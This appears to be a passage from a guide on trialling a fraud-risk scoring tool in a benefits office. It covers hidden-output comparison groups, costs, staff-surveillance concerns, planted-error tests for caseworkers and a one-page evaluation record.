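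Some changes happen unannounced, so after launch the office keeps hiding the output on a random 5% of claims, about 200 a month, and compares them with the others every quarter. It also checks whether some groups of claimants face more investigations than others. DWP calls a ratio between two groups "notable" if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, and the office uses the same range to decide when to look further. ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide, suggests having a fall-back in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system. The office names a manager who can switch off the scores the same day, and officials would then decide claims as they did in Step 1.

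### Cost

*AI as an intervention* calls randomised trials of medical AI expensive and recommends silent trials as an earlier stage. The benefits office's trial costs much less, because officials would decide the claims anyway and the office knows each decision at once. The assessor spends 40 hours on the map and 20 on the shadow-mode files, officials spend 110 on the test claims, the audit of reasons takes 52, and an analyst needs about 150. The total, about 370 hours, is a little over a quarter of the time officials spend deciding one month's claims. The software change that hides scores is an additional cost, and is cheapest if the office writes it into the contract before buying the system.

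The office may find it harder to get expertise than staff time. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* warns that empirical tests of oversight require substantial skill in research methods, which an office of 40 officials may well lack. A university department could design the trial, and the office could run it.

### Staff surveillance

The assessment records who accepted which wrong recommendation, and managers may want to use this to reward or penalise officials. Buser and colleagues report that some airports do this with screeners, based on their results on projected images. If the benefits office did the same, its officials would have a new reason to fear mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people with cases known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding a recommendation does not harm their careers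 where staff have speed targets.

A league table of benefits officials would probably also be unreliable, because each official sees only five wrong recommendations. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. At the airport, each screener had to see about 100 projected images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison, and 214 on average for the 0.8 recommended when results have consequences for individuals. If officials differ from one another about as much as screeners do, the same formula gives a reliability of about 0.1 for five recommendations, so differences in the table would mostly reflect luck.

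However, claimants deserve protection from an official who accepts every flag without reading it, and anonymous results don't provide that. The office can protect them through ordinary supervision, in which a senior official rereads some of everyone's files and discusses them. For the assessment, the office tells staff in advance what it will test, reports results only for groups, and deletes names once the analyst has linked the answers.

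### Withholding a useful tool

If the tool works, hiding its output for half of the claims in Step 3 lets some fraud through. But nobody knows yet whether it works, and those claims are handled as all claims were the month before. Showing the output is also risky, because a false flag costs an honest claimant three weeks' money. A short trial exposes fewer people to either harm than an untested launch would.

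Once there is good evidence that a tool helps, permanently withholding it from 5% of cases is harder to defend. The loss depends on how much the tool achieves. Civil Service World reports that correct flags from DWP's model lead to about 2,300 refusals a year, less than 0.2% of advances. Withholding that model from a random 5% of requests would miss about 115 of those refusals a year, or fewer if other checks caught some of them. That loss seems acceptable in return for knowing whether the model still helps.

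The same trade-off would be much harder to justify where a missed case could lead to a death. In that situation, an organisation can record the unaided decision first, then show the highest scores to a second person before anyone acts on the decision. This preserves the comparison and still alerts someone to the high-scoring cases.

### What a small organisation can do

A charity with three caseworkers and 300 applications a year cannot find 900 unflagged cases for each arm. It can still map the decision, run the tool for a few months without showing caseworkers the scores, and then, on every fifth case, ask them to record their own answer before opening the score. Answering first may change how they use the score, but the charity would at least see which decisions they revise.

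A small test with planted errors can be enough to show that checking is poor. If caseworkers catch 3 of 10 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%, which is wide but rules out the claim that they catch nearly all of them. Showing that checking is good takes more cases, because even caseworkers who catch 30 out of 30 could still be missing up to about one error in ten. Ten charities that use the same product in the same way could pool their tests, or ask the supplier to organise a joint trial as a condition of renewing the contract.

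### The completed record

The benefits office's one-page record covers version 1.0 of the tool, with 40 officials, a threshold of 70 and twenty minutes per claim.

| Stage | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The tool predicts any wrong payment, including honest mistakes, but the screen says "high risk". It flags 30% of claims. Late wages explained 22 of 100 flagged claims that officials had paid unaided. | The supplier corrects the earnings comparison and replaces the red label with the figures to check. The head of claims keeps scores hidden until the office has repeated Steps 2 to 5 on the new version. |
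| Rationale | Most of the expected saving came from shorter reading time. Reasons that cited independent evidence fell from 70% to 50% when officials saw the output. The office does not know whether the tool helps officials find more fraud. | The director withdraws the savings estimate. After launch, officials give reasons on a random tenth of claims, whether or not they agree with the tool. |
| Implementation | Seeing the output raised investigations of flagged claims from 60% to 80% and cut those of unflagged claims from 20% to 14%. Officials caught 62 of 100 planted errors in twenty minutes per claim (95% interval 52% to 71%) and 45 in six. | Officials keep twenty minutes per claim and open every claim. After launch, the software hides the output on a random 5%. The operations manager can switch off the scores, and answers for repeating the work when a trigger occurs. |
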